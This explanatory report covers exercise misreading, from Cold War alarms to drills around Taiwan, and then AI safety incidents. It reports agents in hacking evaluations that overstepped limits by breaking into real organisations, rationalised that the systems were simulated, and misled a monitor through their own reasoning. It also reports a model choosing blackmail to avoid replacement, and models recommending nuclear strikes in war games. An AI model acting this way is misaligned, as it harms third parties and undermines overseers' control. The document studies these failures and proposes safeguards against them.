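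The alternative is to judge an exercise by what the forces could do from where they stand, whatever their stated purpose. This protects a country better against surprise, but it requires reacting to nearly every large exercise. Reacting was expensive for Israel in May 1973, and in November 1983 such a reaction might have frightened the Soviets further. A government can reduce the risk by choosing measures that help it survive an attack but cannot be used to start one, such as calling up medical staff or dispersing aircraft without loading weapons. It can also demand an explanation from the state holding the exercise.

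### Notification agreements

Governments have tried to make exercises easier for other states to interpret by announcing them in advance. By March 1984 some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises, according to a heavily redacted CIA memorandum. Brezhnev protested the 1979 alarm after it happened, but an agreement to give notice could prevent some alarms.

| Agreement | What states must announce | Notice | Position in 2026 |
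|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document (1990, last revised in 2011) | Land exercises with at least 9,000 troops, or with set numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles or guns | 42 days | Still in place, but Russia has largely stopped applying it |
| US–Soviet agreement on missile launches (1988) | Each launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area | 24 hours | Not known to have ended |
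| US–Soviet agreement on strategic exercises (1989) | One major exercise a year that includes heavy bombers | 14 days | Not known to have ended, but little public evidence of its use |

The Vienna Document, a political commitment among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, requires states to give 42 days' notice of certain military exercises. They must also open exercises to foreign observers, generally when 13,000 or more troops take part. The 42-day rule does not apply to exercises held without advance warning to the troops involved. In February 2014, Russia ordered a surprise drill of about 150,000 troops the day before its soldiers seized the parliament in Crimea.

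The document also lets a member ask another to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022, and said two days later that Russia had not answered. Russia and Belarus had said that their exercise was below the size that required notice. A state planning an attack has every reason to ignore the question, but its silence is still informative, because a state running an ordinary exercise could easily answer.

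Parts of the system still work. Belarus invited foreign observers to Zapad 2025, its joint exercise with Russia in September 2025, and two American officers attended. But observers see only what their hosts choose to show them, and Russia held much of the exercise on its own territory.

The 1988 launch agreement is much narrower and covers only missile launches. If it had been in force in March 1980, American officers would have known beforehand where the missiles fired from the Kuril Islands were meant to land. The two governments send the notices through centres in Washington and Moscow that they set up to reduce the risk of nuclear war. When Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, its foreign ministry said Russia would keep announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026, but the launch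 agreement, which is separate, did not.

The agreement does not cover intermediate-range missiles. Russia fired a new one, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The Kremlin said it had warned Washington 30 minutes before, although it did not consider itself obliged to. Even a hostile government may want its rival to know that a missile is not the start of a nuclear attack.

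China belongs to none of these three agreements. It signed an understanding with the United States in 2014 on announcing major military activities, but the announcements are voluntary.

The 1989 agreement also covers less than its title suggests. It requires only one notice a year, which is not enough to cover every large nuclear exercise, and it does not apply to command post exercises without bombers, such as Able Archer. Because governments do not routinely publish the notices they exchange, outsiders cannot easily tell whether either US–Russian agreement is working as intended. Anyone relying on the agreements should ask the national notification centre what notices it has received.

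### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Even a notice that reaches the right country may not reach the people watching the radar. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. On the Russian radar at Olenegorsk, it looked like a missile from an American submarine. One fear was that it carried a nuclear weapon that would explode high above Russia and blind the radars before a larger attack.

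The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase through which he could authorise a nuclear launch. By most accounts, tracking the rocket took about eight of the ten minutes available for a decision. The operators then established that it was heading out to sea, and it came down near Spitsbergen as planned, 24 minutes after launch.

The scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia. The Russian foreign ministry received the notice in good time but did not pass it to the General Staff. An unnamed Russian general later said that the message included a request to tell seafarers, and that officials had taken this literally and told only sailors.

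The 1988 launch agreement would not have helped, since it did not cover Norwegian research rockets. A better procedure would have required the radar's duty officer to confirm that he had the notice. If he had not confirmed by the day before the launch, the scientists could have telephoned Moscow or delayed the launch.

A notice should also be specific enough for a crew to check. If it gives only the week of a rocket launch, the crew may dismiss a real missile that appears in the same week. If it gives the place, time and direction of flight, they can compare each with the radar track and treat any difference as a reason for alarm.

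### Drills around Taiwan

Taiwan is where officials now worry most that an exercise could turn into an attack. China held large drills around the island in April 2025 (Strait Thunder) and again in late December (Justice Mission), and announced each on the morning it began.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, said in February 2025 that China's manoeuvres around Taiwan were rehearsals. He warned that exercises were becoming so frequent that they could soon hide the signs of a real operation. In its defence report that October, Taiwan's defence ministry said that China might turn a drill into an attack with little warning. Taiwan's forces had already begun practising a rapid move from peacetime duties to combat readiness.

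China probably could not hide a landing by hundreds of thousands of troops this way. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, wrote in 2022 that China would have to prepare for an invasion for many months, in ways that outsiders could see. It would increase missile production, stop releasing soldiers from service, and build up field hospitals and blood stocks. His argument is less convincing for a blockade or a missile strike, which China could begin with many of the ships, aircraft and rocket units that already take part in the drills.

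Taiwan therefore needs different warning rules for different kinds of attack. It can wait for signs of mobilisation before treating an exercise as a possible invasion. For a blockade, the best sign available may be ships staying after the announced end of a drill or stopping merchant vessels during the drill.

### AI for strategic warning

Software could be good at comparing each new drill with hundreds of earlier ones. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to help people decide faster, and that people would remain in charge. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warned that even AI outside the nuclear chain of command could raise the risk of escalation, for example by leaving leaders less time to decide.

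Modern software could sort RYaN's reports far better than the KGB's computers could, but it would have the same shortage of examples. Engineers can train a model on many exercises that ended peacefully, but on very few that turned into attacks and on no nuclear surprise attacks. A model trained only on this record could be right nearly every time by predicting that the next build-up will also end peacefully. Its designers could make it more sensitive, but they would be choosing how many false alarms to accept, much as the KGB's specialists chose their weights.

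A rival could also influence what the model learns. If China used more ships and sailed them closer to Taiwan in each drill, a system that kept updating its baseline would gradually stop reporting the drills. Israeli analysts similarly grew used to Egypt's repeated mobilisations. One safeguard is to compare each drill with a fixed record from several years ago as well as with recent drills.

If a warning system outputs only a score, like RYaN's 45%, a commander has no evidence to check. A list of what differs from earlier drills, with the source and date of each report, would let an officer see that five warnings came from one airlift, or that blood supplies had been moved this time.

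## AI agents that are told they are in a simulation

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The instructions for each test described a simulation with no internet connection, but there was a connection, and the models treated the organisations they found through it as part of the exercise. The models made the same error, *real read as exercise*, that led to the missile launch from *Chin Jiang*.

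### Six runs, three organisations

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides a piece of information, the "flag", on a machine and the player has to break in and retrieve it. Before releasing a model, AI companies use such exercises to measure how well it can hack. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in released versions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed that the environments had it.

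Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and were not misled about it. Anthropic found six runs in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems, four of them involving the same organisation. The earliest dated from April. By 30 July Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

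Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, carried out the four runs against one organisation. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. After failing to make progress against the simulated target, the model found the real company online, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop in any of them. In two of the runs, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

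Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but a model learns from text collected before its release, so the true date can look wrong to it.

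The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, could not reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine was not part of the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped without being told to.

In July, Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that the newest model was the one that stopped. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour.

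### The September reassessment

Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew part of that account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had said. Its researchers had since replayed the runs from chosen points, edited the evidence the models saw and paused the runs to ask questions. They concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to get the flag. Both tendencies varied a good deal between models.

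In one experiment, researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from the network, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time during the run. Interpreting the 79% also requires knowing how often the fresh copies mistake a good simulation for a real system. Still, ambiguous evidence alone can hardly explain such a large gap.

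The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. When it published the package, almost none did, although it had seen far more evidence by then.

As on *Chin Jiang*, this was still a case of *real read as exercise*, whatever the models believed. It is hard to say what a model believes, so "believed" is best taken as shorthand for what the model's statements and choices imply about its surroundings.

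Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. It also found a way onto the internet and broke into an outsider's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

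Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company whose models caused the harm. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says METR will have access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

Two other METR publications from that autumn are easy to mistake for the investigation's results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on an internal Anthropic document, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report of 5 November covers how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and is separate from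 the investigation. Anyone who needs to rely on Anthropic's figures will need the investigation's own findings.

### Evaluation awareness

In these incidents the models mistook real systems for a test. AI researchers also worry about models that recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

In 2025, AI models could already tell tests from ordinary use fairly well. Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts of both and asked them to judge which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, while people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

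Agents with this awareness can behave very differently. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, gave 16 models access to the email of fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that it had the means to blackmail him. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one version designed to leave it few alternatives.

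The researchers also ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs in which it said the scenario was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. By May 2026, several later models had stopped attempting blackmail in the original test, but Anthropic cautioned, according to Exame, that these models might have known about the test beforehand.

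Hacking exercises show the opposite pattern. After the July disclosure, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag test that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In about three quarters of those runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, its reasoning treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. In none of the severely harmful runs did its reasoning state that both the systems and the people were real.

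The two patterns probably differ because a model that suspects a test of its honesty has reason to think that someone is checking, while a model that suspects a network is simulated has reason to think that nobody will be hurt. An armed force that tests an agent on a practice range could therefore see it behave better or worse than it would in an operation, and could not tell which from the range results alone.

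### Can the agent's own belief protect real systems?

An agent that knew which systems were real could in principle be trusted to leave them alone. The argument against relying on this has three premises:

1. What an agent does to a target depends on whether it believes the target is real.
2. It forms that belief from its instructions and from what it sees on the network.
3. A realistic exercise copies what a real network would show.

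If all three hold, an agent on a real network may see exactly what it would see in an exercise and act the same way, so its belief about which one it is in cannot be the safeguard.

The incidents support the claim about instructions and cues well. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, and Mythos 5 and the research model explained away much of the evidence that there was. A matching name was enough to lead Opus 4.7 to a real company. Anthropic also suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated.

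Even an agent that weighed the evidence fairly could go wrong for that reason. Suppose it has worked on 1,000 simulated networks for every real one, and then sees something that is 50 times as common on real networks as on simulated ones. The odds that this network is real are 50 to 1,000, which is a probability of a little under 5%. Mythos 5 happened to estimate 5% when researchers paused its run and asked how likely it was that the system was real. They then asked why it was going ahead despite that chance of attacking a real system, and it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%.

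That answer was typical. When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Even a small chance of real harm is a reason to stop, which is why a soldier would not point a rifle at a colleague if there were one chance in twenty that it was loaded.

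Cybersecurity exercises commonly include realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so a realistic target does not by itself prove that the target is real. But fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the evidence correctly when they saw it without the rest of the run. A model with a reason to continue could find enough room for doubt even if the exercise could be told apart from the real internet.

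The evidence counts most against the premise that behaviour follows belief. The researchers replayed the three main incidents from points where the model was about to act against a real system or had originally stopped. The table shows how often each model continued. The rates can be compared only within a model, because the starting points differ.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Replays in which it went on |
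|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the machine was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
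| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | Made the company look fictitious | 100% |
| Research model | Wrote into its reasoning that the target was real | 0% |

With the added signs, Mythos 5 mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it continued just as often. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so more proof made no difference. It held back when it learned that it lacked permission.

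This weakens the argument but strengthens its conclusion. Giving agents correct beliefs would be enough if they always acted on them, but some carry on whatever they believe, so correct beliefs may not protect anyone.

The zeros in the table are the best evidence for the opposing view. Bluntly stating that a system was real or off limits worked almost every time, although Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to upload its package in 22% of those replays. But someone has to know that the statement is needed, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environments were open, so nobody could correct the models.

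### The model that stopped

The research model did work out for itself that its target was real, and stopped, but only after it had broken into a company's systems. After losing its original target, it had run a series of checks and reasoned at great length about whether the internet it was seeing was real. It concluded that this was a sealed replica, and later took the neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets.

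Its decision to stop was also mostly luck. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions, but if it tends to make the same choice each time, it might never stop.

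A company's name prompted the model to stop. When the name was fictitious instead, the model never stopped, so a real company whose name looked invented might have had no protection.

Newer models do somewhat better. In the simulated capture-the-flag test, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. When researchers substituted them for the research model at the point where it had stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays and Opus 5 in none. Better training is worthwhile, but these failure rates would be unacceptable in a missile key.

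Unlike Jeremy Powell in 2001, who could ask the caller, the models worked alone for hours with nobody to ask.

### Checking the isolation from outside

Because the agent cannot be relied on to recognise a real system, people and other equipment have to keep it away from one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that the company now follows and asks outside testers to follow if they run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

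By default, a test environment should have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic also recommends having the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

Someone needs to try to reach an outside address from every machine in the exercise, including those that the agent will control only if it succeeds. The research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, so an engineer who tested only the machine where it started could have found no internet connection. One named person should also be responsible for the result of this test, because in July each company had misunderstood what the other was providing.

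Invented names need checking too. If the scenario's writers had looked up the target's name and chosen a different one, Opus 4.7 would not have confused a real company with its target. Internet standards reserve some address endings, such as ".test" and ".example", so that no real organisation can hold them. These endings make a scenario less realistic, but a mistyped or leaked address that uses one won't lead to a real organisation.

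### A list of targets that the network enforces

None of the four prompts in these incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if the agent turns out to have access. If the second sentence turns out to be false, the agent has to explain the contradiction, and the models in these incidents did so by deciding that the internet was fake.

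Written instructions also become less effective as a run goes on. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted targets just before a harmful action, it stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped in only 40%. These runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

The network should therefore enforce the same list. A gateway that the agent cannot alter allows connections to the listed addresses, and blocks and records all other attempts. Like the training simulator on *Chin Jiang*, the gateway works whatever the agent believes. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told the Associated Press that safety increasingly depends on what authority an agent has and which actions require approval (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

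The list of permitted addresses can be wrong. If someone enters a stranger's address by mistake, the gateway will let an agent attack that stranger. A second person should confirm who owns each address and that the owner has agreed. A gateway also controls which machines an agent can reach much better than what the agent does on them, so a permitted machine must not have an unguarded connection of its own.

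### Watching the run

Anthropic found the intrusions by reading transcripts, sometimes months later. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido Security said the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built software that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

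Most monitoring software of this kind is itself an AI model, and the agent's reasoning can mislead it. When Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the agent's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

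A monitor that relies on the agent's account adds little to it, just as a command post adds little by repeating NORAD's data. The monitor should compare each connection with the list of targets, which it can do without determining whether the environment is real. The agent's reasoning is still useful as a second check because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. The monitor would probably not have raised an alarm about the research model if the model had not written about the harm it had done.

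Testers also cannot rely on the affected organisations to report a break-in. Two of them learned of the break-in from Anthropic.

### A condition for stopping

An exercise for human crews ends with an order. For an agent, the testers have to decide beforehand what will end the run and make sure the run actually stops. It should end if the agent contacts an unlisted address or loses its target. The research model's target was set to run for only 24 hours, and when the target shut down, the model looked for something else to attack.

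Testers can also stop a run when the agent tries something that no exercise should need, such as spending money or opening an account with an outside company. To publish its package, Mythos 5 looked for funds and registered with an outside email provider. Testers could have stopped the run at either step, long before any other system installed the package.

Agents should also have a way to stop themselves. Researchers replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where the model found its target gone, it ended the task within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in 40% of replays. The option therefore works best before the agent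 has started improvising.

The Opus 4.6 incident shows why the exit command needs testing. The model sent eight requests to stop, but the command was faulty and the model kept running until it had used up its budget. Testers should try the command before each series of runs, and confirm that the exercise has a solution within its permitted targets, as Anthropic now advises. A person also needs a switch that cuts the agent's network connection without the agent's cooperation.

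### Exercises that need the real internet

Some tests are of little use without internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 this access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Such a test cannot be isolated, so testers have to rely more on the list of targets and live monitoring.

Ordinary tasks can go wrong on the open internet as well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In one incident, recounted by Exame, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create and carry out examples of how to use web pages. It found a page about an unsolved killing, filled in a form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. The message ended up as spam and never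 reached the investigation.

In this case invented data went to real recipients with no label, much as NORAD's test scenario did in 1979. The instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not mention sending forms. A list of prohibited actions will always have such gaps, whereas an agent restricted to a list of permitted actions has to stop and ask about anything the list omits. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

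### What would differ on a military range

All these incidents happened in civilian testing or use, so they don't indicate how often military agents make the same error. A force that discovered such a case on its own range would have reasons to keep it secret.

A military exercise could make the confusion worse, because its designers may copy a particular real network. Suppose a cyber unit builds a replica of an adversary's air defence network for an agent to practise attacking. The more accurate the replica, the harder it would be for the agent to notice if someone connected it to the real network instead. The unit may also want to use the same agent against the real network one day, so it cannot simply train the agent to refuse. The gateway's list would then be the main difference between an exercise and an act of war. An officer outside the exercise should hold the list for real operations,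 and loading it should require a step that nobody performs in training.

Defensive agents could make the opposite mistake. An agent guarding a network during a drill may be told to expect simulated intruders, and could ignore a real one. As with a human crew, a second agent or a person should stay out of the drill to watch for real intruders.

The US directive on autonomous weapons would not require these rules, because it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. For now, a unit that trains such agents would have to write the rules into its own exercise orders.

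## Taking advice from language models tested in war games

An AI agent can do harm by acting on the wrong network, and a language model, an AI model that reads and writes text, can also do harm by giving a person bad advice. Armed forces cannot wait for a nuclear crisis to learn what a model would advise, so researchers invent crises and record what models recommend. The results are useful to a commander only if the model would give similar advice in a real crisis.

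Two studies from 2024 started much of the debate. Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight countries in a simulated world. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario. Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote both studies, explained in September 2026 why models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended, according to the notes to Schneider and McSpadden's podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (2026).

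Since 2024, researchers have tested newer models, let them play longer games, named real countries and repeated each question. The same model can choose a nuclear strike every time in one test and almost never in another, which makes it harder to say simply that models escalate.

### One model in three tests

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. They could announce one action and take another. At nuclear levels, the software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

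At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use in 95% of the games. He counted every choice from a limited strike upward, including two higher options that were only threats, so the figure may overstate how often nuclear strikes occurred. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

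Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a war game between two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, which compete for a resource called "oranium". Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds and asked each model to recommend Alpha's move in the tenth and last. He varied whether Alpha was losing, level or winning comfortably, and wrote the prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model ran 30 times for each combination of position and language.

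Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The Claude models launched less often in Japanese. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on short policy scenarios about real countries. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and the wording, and gave each prompt to each model five times. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, the model recommended one of five options: no escalation, a conventional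 threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the escalation answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare its results.

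| Test | The model's task | What a nuclear strike would bring | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchent, in English | Choose the last move of a game | Certain victory without retaliation | Launched in every run |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | Ground gained, at the risk of retaliation | Crossed the nuclear-use threshold in all 8 games |
| Payne, without a deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Ground gained, at the risk of retaliation | Crossed the threshold in 1 of 6 games |
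| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a named country | Uncertain | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show a similar gap. In Touchent's English runs, DeepSeek launched 83% to 100% of the time and Gemini 53% to 100%, depending on the scenario. In the benchmark, both recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of calling something a game, but the gap shows that none of these rates alone measures how likely a model is to use nuclear weapons in general.

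### Would a model that escalates in games escalate in war?

Models escalated in the war games in these studies, but much of that escalation may have been a response to the rules rather than a lasting tendency. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that the models would advise escalation in a real war.

In Payne's game, the side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A model that made concessions could expect to lose territory, and the score did not count civilian deaths. Some scenario texts also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. In one, Payne told them that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

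Touchent went further and made launching the winning move in every scenario. He told the models that their leadership expected them to win, and he left civilians and ethics out of the prompt. His launch rates therefore show how often a model launched when doing so would win without retaliation, not how often it would recommend a strike that might provoke retaliation.

The results still have some value despite these rules. When Alpha was winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 launched a strike in every English run, even though Alpha would have won without one. Real orders also leave out what everyone takes for granted, and a human staff officer would hardly need to be told that millions of deaths count against an option. A model that considers only the stated objective would be a dangerous adviser even if its users never ran war games with it.

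Models have also shown restraint when scenarios were worded differently. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave models crisis scenarios in which they could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. In the three English scenarios, they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 valid decisions. He thought the diplomatic language had made them less willing to take risks than they were in civilian scenarios. Six months later he reported nuclear use in nearly every game, but with different models and rules.

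A model can give inconsistent advice even within one test. In the benchmark, all five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although researchers changed only the order of the options. An officer who asks once would have no sign that the next answer might differ.

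### Do models escalate because they know it is a game?

Models may play to win because they recognise a game, which would be reassuring because the results would then not carry over to war. Some of their written reasoning supports this explanation of their play. In one of Touchent's Japanese runs, GPT-5.2 justified a launch partly on the ground that the game had "no modeled cost" for it. Claude Opus 4.6 justified another "from a pure game theory standpoint". In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its assigned "role as aggressor" as a reason to press its advantage.

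The most direct evidence on the effect of framing is a remark in Touchent's account of his method. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when he presented the choice as a move in an academic game. For the models that had refused, the wording therefore determined whether an officer would have received any advice.

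But Touchent did not report how many times each model refused, and the game version also differed from the blunt question by supplying a history, a scale of eleven actions and a goal. Jensen and colleagues got answers to nearly all their prompts without a board game. Even GLM, the model with the most unusable answers, refused only five times in tens of thousands of responses. A detailed scenario with a list of options may be enough to get an answer, even if the prompt doesn't call it a game.

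A refusal also differs from advice to hold back, because it gives the officer no advice. He may reword the question until he gets an answer. If he gets one by wording the question as part of a game, he will have moved the model towards the conditions in which Touchent saw so many launches.

None of the three studies presented the same crisis to the same model both as a game and as a real event, so they cannot establish that models escalate because they think a crisis is invented. Experiments on evaluation awareness suggest that models can behave better or worse when they think they are in a test, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

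A buyer who dismisses the bad results because the models knew they were in a test has to dismiss the good ones too. If conduct in a test does not carry over to real operations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's record of never recommending nuclear use in the benchmark is not evidence of safety.

A third possibility, which depends less on what a model believes, is that a text describing a crisis in scores and levels may not prompt a model to reason about people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) makes the related point that a simulation's level of abstraction can influence how much moral judgement goes into it. Touchent looked at Claude Sonnet's 30 English runs in the scenario where Alpha was winning. The model launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral words, and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. The model produced its reasoning and its decision together, so this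 difference does not prove that the words caused the restraint.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know*, also ran a game with AI players, between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The present evidence does not show where AI escalation comes from.

### When a real briefing is worded like a game

Military staffs write about real crises in much the same language as they use for war games. They call the two sides Blue and Red, state the commander's objective, set a deadline and compare several courses of action. Jensen and colleagues chose a fixed list of options partly because planners present decisions this way.

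Suppose an officer gives a model a real briefing and writes, "Blue must regain the initiative within 12 hours. Rank these five courses of action." The prompt contains a side to support, a goal, a time limit and a list of options, all of which also appeared in Touchent's game. If the model answered as it would in a game, that would be a case of *real read as exercise*. The error would be hard to notice, because a well-written recommendation for Blue reads the same whether the model treated the briefing as real or as a game.

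Nobody has shown that this happens with live briefings, but the experiments show that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's decisions. Touchent reran Claude Sonnet in the scenario where Alpha was winning, with an added instruction to write all its analysis in English. Its launch rate rose from 40% to 93%, although the facts of the crisis had not changed. With an instruction to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37%. A headquarters might put similar instructions, to analyse carefully and in a set language, into a standard template.

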